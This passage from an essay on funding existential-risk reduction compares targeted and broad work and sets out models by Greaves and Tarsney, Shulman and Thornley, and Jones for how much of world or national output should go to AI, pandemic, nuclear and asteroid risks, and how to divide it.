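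Someone who can estimate the effect of doubling each budget hardly needs to assume logarithmic returns, since she can divide each effect by its cost. The assumption matters more to people without such an estimate, because it gives them a reason to think that a doubling achieves something similar in a small field and a large one, and so that *a*/*b* isn't extremely small.

### Which broad dollar?

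One objection to the larger ratios is that they seem to exaggerate how well funded broad work is. They count all spending on schools, but almost nobody pays for schools to reduce existential risk.

The right ratio depends on where the next broad dollar would go. Suppose again that 1 percent of education spending affects the risk. A gift to a general school budget would presumably be divided among subjects as existing money is, so only one cent of each dollar would reach the part that matters. That cent would do 100 times as much good as the formula implies for a cent spread over all of education, because it adds to an amount of spending 100 times smaller. The two effects cancel out, so the ratio of 5,000 is correct for a general gift, even though most of the money counted in it is irrelevant to the risk.

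The ratio of 50 is correct if the funder can put the whole dollar into the relevant 1 percent, for example by paying for microbiology courses for future public health officials. To do that, the funder must be able to tell which courses matter. A fair comparison would also let a targeted funder choose carefully. If only a third of targeted spending is useful and the funder can find that third, the product in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the broad dollar does about seven times as much good as the targeted dollar, instead of 20 times.

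The objection is therefore a good reason to choose carefully which kinds of education to fund, but it does not justify general spending on schools. A funder who selects courses for their effect on a few dangers is also partly doing targeted work.

### Neglected broad work

Some broad work receives very little money. Governments spend trillions of dollars on schools but comparatively little on checking whether their own predictions come true. Greaves and Tarsney suggest training more professional forecasters, finding better ways to direct their work and using their forecasts. These forecasts might show, for example, when human-level AI is likely to arrive, who will build it and how quickly it will improve afterwards.

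Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $50 million a year on better forecasting for public institutions, one-fifteenth of what it spends on strictly targeted work. By the same formula, the next dollar does more in forecasting if doubling the forecasting budget would lower the risk by more than one-fifteenth as much as doubling the targeted budget would, which seems quite possible. Ord's argument is no reason to prefer targeted work over broad work that is just as neglected. It also doesn't support every targeted cause, since climate finance is about a third as large as all spending on education.

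A funding gap also doesn't show whether the work does good or harm. *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin 2017), an interview, raises the concern that tools for increasing growth or productivity also help people who do harm, whether or not they mean to. If faster growth raises existential risk, *b* is negative and spending more on growth is a mistake, however little funding it receives. Wiblin and Beckstead thought that better values, wiser decisions and better forecasts were less likely to backfire. A donor's money might also be a large share of the total in these areas, so they are stronger alternatives to targeted work than general growth or schooling.

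### Whether there are enough good projects

A small field may have too few good projects or capable people to use more money well. Beckstead said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then worked for, was struggling to find people to work on AI strategy, the political question of how companies and states should handle very powerful systems. He contrasted effective altruism with Teach for America, which recruits large numbers of graduates and trains them all for the same kind of job. He said effective altruism had no comparable role and did not need 2,000 people working on AI strategy.

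The shortage of people was a serious limit at the time, but AI safety has since grown from dozens of people to around a thousand. For many other risks, the number is still in the tens, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. The growth in AI safety shows that a shortage of people can ease within a few years if somebody pays to train and employ them, though it doesn't prove that the newer projects are as good as the older ones.

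A shortage of good projects also has to be severe to outweigh a large gap in funding. In the example with a ratio of 5,000, the targeted dollar did five times as much good as the broad one, so targeted work would still match broad work if four out of every five targeted dollars went to useless projects. But if a field has no room for more money this year, the funder should save it or pay for training, since the formula applies to money that somebody can use.

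### Benefits that broad work brings now

The comparison so far covers only existential risk, but schools also make people richer, healthier and better informed within their own lifetimes. Including these benefits strengthens the case for broad work, by an amount that depends mainly on how much the funder cares about future generations.

On the cautious figures given earlier, work on AI is about a third as cost-effective as mosquito nets if only people alive now count, but thousands of times as cost-effective as nets if future generations count too. So for a funder who counts only the present generation, a broad project that helped people today as much per dollar as nets do would be better than AI work, even if the project had no effect on existential risk. For a funder who counts everyone equally and accepts a long future, those present benefits would make almost no difference to the comparison.

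The present benefits of broad work also help explain why it is so well funded. Parents pay for their children's schooling, and voters support governments that pay for it. Beckstead made a similar point about economic growth, which every company that wants to succeed already pursues. If broad work reduces existential risk as a by-product, the risk will keep falling without help from donors who care about the far future. Those donors can expect fewer people to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe.

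### Whether low spending is a warning

Funders may also neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found that nothing works. Anyone who treats low spending as a sign of opportunity will sometimes be drawn to hopeless projects.

Neglect is a reason to investigate a field, but the investigation can still end in a refusal, as it did when Open Philanthropy studied meat grown from animal cells. Few philanthropists were funding the research, and a cheap product could have greatly reduced factory farming. Beckstead and his colleagues spent a couple of hundred hours on the question, talking to people in the field and estimating the lowest price the product might reach. They couldn't see how the cost would fall far enough, and the scientists with no stake in the answer were mostly very sceptical. The foundation invested instead in Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes from plants.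 Beckstead recognised that such a large potential benefit might seem to justify a long shot, but he thought a funder who wants long shots should look for the best ones. He said he was still unsure whether the decision was right, but the method was sensible.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that calling one problem 100 times as tractable as another is a very strong claim. It requires believing that one of the problems is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for solving the other. If differences in tractability never exceeded a factor of 100, they could easily cancel a 50-fold gap in funding but would fall well short of cancelling a 5,000-fold one.

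That limit doesn't apply directly to *a*/*b*, which also depends on how much of the total risk each kind of work can reach. For instance, broad work might help with dangers nobody has thought of, which targeted work usually can't. It is also reasonable to doubt that anyone has a feasible plan for some dangers. For pandemics, Beckstead answered this doubt by listing projects, such as cheaper and faster diagnosis, drugs that work against many kinds of virus, and ways to immunise a population more quickly. Each would plausibly help in a severe outbreak, but we can't infer from this how much any of them would reduce the risk of extinction. It is harder to agree on such a list for AI, because researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen.

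### How opinion has moved

Beckstead left the choice between targeted and broad work open in 2013, but by the time of the 2017 interview he increasingly favoured targeted work. One reason he gave was that targeted work is more neglected, since many more people already want what broad work offers. The main reason, he said, was that the arguments about particular dangers, especially AI, had held up better in debate than he had expected. For a while he had been waiting for better-informed people to give a "secret argument" that AI was less important than it seemed, and he largely hadn't heard one.

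This is weak evidence by itself. Beckstead worked at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk and then at the largest foundation funding work on AI risk and biosecurity, so he mostly met people who already took these dangers seriously. His general rule is more useful. He thinks people should lean towards broad work if they believe nobody can plan for things that are more than five or ten years away and depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, and towards targeted work if they think some of these dangers are foreseeable enough to prepare for, a view he had come to hold more firmly.

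He called it plausible that the most important task is to give powerful countries well-functioning institutions. He said the choice between targeted and broad work depends on how large the catastrophic risks are, how far anyone can reduce them, and how likely a good future is if no catastrophe happens. He also said his work had changed less than his opinions. Part of his job was to support the growth of effective altruism, which he placed between targeted and broad.

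In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, discussed a finer classification. He separated people who would save resources for later from people who want to act now. According to 80,000 Hours, he divided the second group into those who favour broad work, those who target existential risks and those who target other trajectory changes. The last group is easy to overlook if one assumes that targeted work always aims to prevent extinction.

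MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* gives broad aims more weight than Ord did. It recommends taking actions that seem good on many views of the future, keeping options open and learning more. It presents preventing extinction, improving moral values and continuing technological progress as ways to help future generations. *My take on What We Owe the Future* argues that MacAskill underestimates the risk of a takeover by AI with bad goals, overestimates the risk of stagnation and isn't clear enough about priorities. If the first two criticisms are right, the book makes *a* too small and *b* too large, and both errors favour broad work.

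In 2025 MacAskill made a different argument in a series of essays for Forethought. Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that if it survives, the future will be only 10 percent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 2 percent of the best possible future's value (20 percent times 10 percent). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 72 percent (80 percent times 90 percent). On these illustrative numbers, the second gain is 36 times as large as the first.

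The result is sensitive to the assumed quality of the future. If a surviving humanity would achieve half of what is possible instead of a tenth, ensuring survival gains 10 percent and improving the future gains 40 percent, so the second problem is only four times as large. The comparison is also between solving each problem completely. Under the original assumption of a tenth, if doubling spending on improving the future solved only a 36th as large a share of its problem as doubling spending on survival did, the two doublings would do equal good. The next dollar would then do more in whichever field had less funding.

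The argument does not clearly favour broad work either. Spreading better values is one way to try to improve the future, but so is working to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, which is a targeted attempt at a trajectory change. Greaves and Tarsney warn that grouping all such efforts together could make many intractable projects look better than they are, because people would associate them with the strong case for reducing risks from technology. A funder who accepts MacAskill's numbers still has to estimate what each project would achieve.

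80,000 Hours now ranks the risks from advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems, and it considers engineered pandemics potentially more destructive than climate change and far more neglected. Within AI, however, people disagree about whether to pause development, speed it up or put it under a single national project. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd prefers projects that would help, or at least do little harm, according to many of these positions, and then looks for those that are most neglected relative to how much good they could do. People usually argue for broad work on the grounds that a good project should not depend on one view of the future, but Todd uses this idea to choose between targeted projects.

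## How much targeted work should receive in total

Each extra dollar of targeted work does less good than the last, so a funder who knows that the next dollar does more good there than in broad work still has to work out when to stop. Take again someone who thinks that doubling broad spending would reduce existential risk 1,000 times as much as doubling targeted spending would. If broad spending means all spending on education, the next targeted dollar now does nearly eight times as much good as the next broad dollar, but the two do equal good once targeted spending reaches $5.8 billion, or 0.005 percent of world output. From then on, she should add $1,000 to broad work for every extra dollar of targeted work.

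Her answer depends on comparing targeted work with education. Most writers who discuss how much targeted work should receive in total compare it with ordinary consumption or with aid to poor people, and their answers range from almost nothing to most of the world's income.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney's minimal and expansive forms of longtermism also differ over how much money should be spent on helping the far future. On the minimal form, the world may need to move only a modest sum, say less than 2 percent of its GDP, into reducing existential risks from technology. Beyond that, the best ways to help the far future might do no more good than the best ways to help people now. On the expansive form, helping the far future would do more good than helping people now even after people had devoted over half of world GDP to it.

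The usual arguments can't settle which form is right, because they rest on estimates of what projects achieve near today's level of spending. Someone could accept every estimate for asteroid surveys and AI research and still think good opportunities would run out once spending reached 1 percent of GDP.

Some evidence suggests that projects with lasting effects would run out fairly soon. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, points out that large changes often have surprisingly little lasting effect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and least. There may be exceptions, such as lasting damage to trust in the African regions that lost the most people to the slave trade.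 Thorstad also accepts that effects on the far future may have determined the best choice when the US Congress considered funding the asteroid search. But if such cases are rare, a growing budget will soon have to pay for projects whose effects fade.

### From a quarter of one percent to 71 percent

Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model to show how wide the range is. In the model, the world divides its income between present consumption and reducing existential risk. They assume that world GDP is about $100 trillion, that 0.001 percent of it, or $1 billion, now goes to reducing existential risk, and that both kinds of spending have logarithmic returns. They also assume that another dollar spent on reducing existential risk does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone living in extreme poverty on about $500 a year.

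1. If everyone in the world had $500 a year, total consumption would be about 4 percent of world GDP. At that level, another dollar of consumption would do as much good as a dollar given to the poorest people today.
2. With logarithmic returns, a dollar does a tenth as much good once spending has risen tenfold. The advantage of 10 therefore disappears when spending on existential risk reaches 0.01 percent of GDP.
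3. So the next dollar does equal good on both sides when consumption is 4 percent of GDP and risk reduction is 0.01 percent, a ratio of 400 to 1.
4. Logarithmic returns keep this ratio the same at any total. Dividing all of world GDP at 400 to 1 gives risk reduction 1/401, or about 0.25 percent.

If the advantage is 10,000 instead of 10, it disappears only when spending on existential risk reaches 10 percent of GDP. The ratio is then 4 to 10, and risk reduction should receive 10/14 of world GDP, or about 71 percent. Writing *k* for the advantage over aid to the poorest, both results follow from

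best share for risk reduction = *k* / (*k* + 4,000)

| Advantage over aid to the poorest (*k*) | Best share of world GDP | Increase over 0.001 percent | Left for each person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% | 25 times | $12,497 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 250 times | $12,469 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 2,400 times | $12,195 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20,000 times | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 71,000 times | $3,571 |

The gap between 0.25 and 71 percent comes entirely from *k*. The share stays below 2 percent if *k* is less than about 80, and exceeds half if *k* is more than 4,000. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put *k* at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they consider this whole range reasonable. Estimates differ so much mainly because people disagree about how many future lives are at stake. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, work on AI does 4,000 times as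 much good as mosquito nets if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. If nets do about as much good as cash, that implies spending half of world GDP. With 10¹⁸ lives, the formula gives 99.99 percent, which is a good reason to doubt it that far from today's spending.

Reaching even 0.25 percent would mean multiplying today's budget by 250, which is already a bold extrapolation, and reaching 71 percent would mean multiplying it by 71,000. The model also assumes that everyone ends up with the same income, which no government is likely to arrange. This matters less than it seems to, because if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, taking 1 percent of everyone's income reduces total welfare by the same amount whether or not incomes are equal.

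In the first row of the table, targeted work should grow 25-fold even though it is only as good as aid to the poorest. The money comes from people with an average of $12,500 a year, to whom a dollar is worth a twenty-fifth as much as it is to someone living on $500. So it can be right to spend more of an average taxpayer's money on targeted work without moving any from the aid budget.

### Governments that count only their own citizens

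Shulman and Thornley try to avoid the dispute over future lives by asking what a government should spend if it applies the same cost-benefit tests it uses for road safety. They propose a ten-year American package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, nuclear diplomacy, research on AI safety, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and sewage for unfamiliar pathogens. The listed costs come to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

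They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of the 1.85 percent they estimate. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which is at least five-ninths of humanity. The benefit to Americans is then

1. 0.1 percent × 5/9 × 330 million people, or about 181,500 lives
2. worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses
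3. worth $646 billion after discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years.

The package therefore passes the test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is more realistic. With a fall of that size, each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are about 20 times the costs.

The 0.1 points is a judgment, which they defend by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would not be worth its cost on the cautious assumptions. The pandemic projects, which account for roughly 94 percent of the listed cost, have better support. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly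 chance of a similar pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic projects cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves even if they prevented nothing worse than COVID-19.

When a draft appeared online, one reader objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while parts of it fail. For example, if half of the $400 billion produced nine-tenths of the $646 billion benefit, the other half would return only $65 billion for $200 billion. The reader also pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life at about a fifth as much in such tests. Britain's benefits would therefore be about 25 times smaller, so even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley replied that the cautious assumptions understate the benefits and that smaller countries could share the cost. But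 international agreements are hard to reach, which weakens a case that relies on them.

Whether a project is worth funding also depends on which others are funded. Economists have shown that if society faces five possible catastrophes and averting each one passes a cost-benefit test by itself, it may still be best to avert only three. Paying for some projects leaves people with less to spend, which can make the rest too expensive.

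Shulman and Thornley add that a government using these tests would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. They expect returns to fall steeply, partly because each project reduces the value of the others. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 percent. Safer research that halves the first chance would remove half a percentage point on its own, as would an observatory that halves the second, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

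This claim requires returns to fall faster than logarithmically. If returns were logarithmic, each doubling of spending would remove the same amount of risk. Going from $750 million a year to the package's $40 billion takes nearly six doublings, and going from there to $2 trillion, over 6 percent of American GDP, takes nearly six more, so the second increase would remove about as much risk as the first.

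They also stop at cost-benefit tests because voters would reject a government that cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in existential risk. But governments can also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each to protect future generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

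### Jones's estimate for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) also leaves out future generations but reaches much larger sums. It starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

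How much to spend depends on what the money buys. In Jones's model, AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending during the period lowers the chance:

risk = part that no spending can remove + removable part × e^(−α × spending)

where α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. Unlike with logarithmic returns, the best amount can therefore be zero.

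The main case assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which spending could remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The model's best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, including risks of up to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

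These budgets appear too large for the benefits that the model assumes. At $10 million per life, eliminating the half of a 1 percent risk that spending can remove is worth $50,000 per person, about 60 percent of a year's GDP per head. Yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that half. The March 2025 version of the formula seems to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The table shows the results if every year's cost is counted and the other inputs stay the same.

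| Risk of extinction from AI over the decade | Best yearly budget, formula as written | Best yearly budget, counting all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this change, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Many AI researchers think it is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, though these estimates are not limited to the next ten years.

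The change matters less if money is more effective than the model's main case assumes. In the main case, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower their combined risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which makes each dollar about 30 times as effective. With roughly that effectiveness and a 1 percent risk, the corrected formula gives a budget of about 1.3 percent of GDP a year. Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, reports the more modest claim that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year. That claim may still be right, but it depends on finding projects far more effective than those in the main case.

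*The Economics of p(doom)* gives another large figure. A planner who accepted one of the lowest expert estimates of the risk would still pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. But that payment assumes the risk would be eliminated completely, which no available work can do, so the figure is an upper limit on what protection is worth rather than a budget for research that might fail.

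### When people and projects run out

The AI safety field couldn't quickly absorb $310 billion a year. At $450,000 per person, that would employ nearly 700,000 people, and only about 1,100 worked in the field in 2025. Even if the field grew by 60 percent a year, it would take almost 14 years to reach that size, longer than the decade in the model. New staff also need experienced people to train them and judge their work, and a funder under pressure to spend may approve projects that increase the danger.

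Computing power is easier to buy, and AI companies already own a great deal of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, 50 percent for making its systems more capable and 45 percent for serving customers. In one scenario, this allocation carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance to 14 percent, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over the dangerous period. The inputs are judgments about risk, so the result shows only that a large shift might be worthwhile. Gan also notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Companies could move computing power much sooner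 than universities could train thousands of researchers, but people would still have to design and check the experiments.

Greaves and Tarsney describe two ways a world devoted to the far future might spend its money. In one, most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or stopping bioterrorists. Farmers grow just enough rice and beans to feed them, and health care and the arts get hardly any money. In the other, returns to targeted work fall so quickly that it needs only a small share of GDP. After that, the best ways to reduce existential risk are effective government, a healthy economy, and people who are free, well educated and hard to radicalise.

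They find the bleak world somewhat less plausible, because real people would burn out or rebel long before it was complete. In the other world, the funder returns to broad work. A country with few trained biologists, for instance, may get little from a larger pandemic budget until its universities improve. But broad work becomes the better choice only once the next targeted dollar does no more good than the next broad one, and neglected broad projects can reach that point long before general schooling does.

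A funder can start increasing the budget without knowing the final total. Someone who thinks *k* is 10 and someone who thinks it is 10,000 disagree about whether to spend 0.25 or 71 percent of world GDP, but both would approve almost eight doublings of today's budget. A funder could double it once, see how many good projects the money attracted, and then decide whether to double it again.

### Dividing the total among dangers

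In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a principle of proportionality for dividing the total funding among dangers. If dangers are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should fund work on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. A danger that makes up a quarter of existential risk would get a quarter of the money.

Four people who spent seven weeks examining the relevant chapter in 2022 objected that Ord offers no proof. He credits the idea to Cotton-Barratt, whose article, they found, only states it as a conjecture. With logarithmic returns, though, the proof is short. If each doubling of the money for a danger removes the same fraction of that danger, the next dollar removes an amount of risk proportional to

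size of the danger / money already spent on it

If each doubling of spending on a danger brings the same amount of progress, the money should be proportional to the risk, because an extra dollar then does equal good against every danger. If progress instead grew with the square root of spending, the money should be proportional to the square of the risk, and a danger three times as large would get nine times as much.

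The table applies the principle to the four fields for which an earlier section estimated spending. It uses Ord's risk figures for this century, including one in a million for asteroids. The third column ranks dangers by their chance of killing at least 5 billion people, using Ord's 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and leaving his other figures unchanged.

| Danger | Share by existential risk | Share by risk of 5 billion deaths | Share of strictly targeted spending in 2025 |
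|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Engineered pandemics | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.8% | 28% | 5% |
| Asteroids | 0.0008% | Close to 0 | 36% |

Asteroid defence receives far more than its share, mostly to find asteroids whose impact humanity would survive. The right share for nuclear war depends on whether the funder cares only about existential catastrophes or also about disasters that humanity would survive. The last column leaves out the billions that governments spend on securing nuclear material. Including that spending would make nuclear work look much less neglected.

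The four critics also object that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, even though he says it matters. They suspect that pandemics are more tractable than AI, because most of the remaining obstacles to reducing pandemic risk are in engineering and regulation. If doubling pandemic funding removed three times as large a fraction of pandemic risk as doubling AI funding removed of AI risk, the two would deserve nearly equal budgets. The principle is a reasonable starting point for someone with no evidence about what works, but funders usually have some evidence.

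Shulman and Thornley's package shows how much the choice of projects can matter. Only about 3 percent of its listed cost is for AI, though they count AI as the largest of the three risks. Perhaps AI safety could not have used much more money when they drew up the list, whereas a national network of pathogen detectors is expensive to build and run.

### Who is deciding

A government can set a large part of the total. It can tax everyone who benefits, which no charity can do, and it can regulate dangerous technology as well as pay for research. But it has to win elections, and its own cost-benefit test will usually justify less than the world as a whole should spend, unless other countries agree to share the cost.

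Foundations can do most by funding projects that governments avoid, such as refuges, research with no short-term benefit, or training people before any agency wants to hire them. They can also pay for advocacy. A $10 million campaign with a 1 percent chance of persuading a government to adopt a $400 billion package shifts $4 billion of government spending on average, though part of that money would come from other useful programmes.

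A single donor doesn't need to spread donations across several risks. Ord advises individuals and groups to bring the world's spending closer to the ideal division, which usually means giving to whichever danger is furthest below its share. A gift of $10,000 adds only one part in 10,000 to a $100 million field, so the best place for the first dollar is almost certainly the best place for the last. AI and engineered pandemics are nearly tied on the table's existential figures, so the choice between them should depend on which project looks better.

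How much one person should give depends on how many others contribute, as well as on the ideal total for the world. If that total were 0.25 percent of world income and everyone gave the same proportion, someone who earns $50,000 would give $125 a year. If the only contributors were people who together earn one percent of the world's income, each would have to give a quarter of their income. Greaves and Tarsney compare this with global poverty, where most conscientious people reject a duty to give away 99 percent of their income but still think they should give something.
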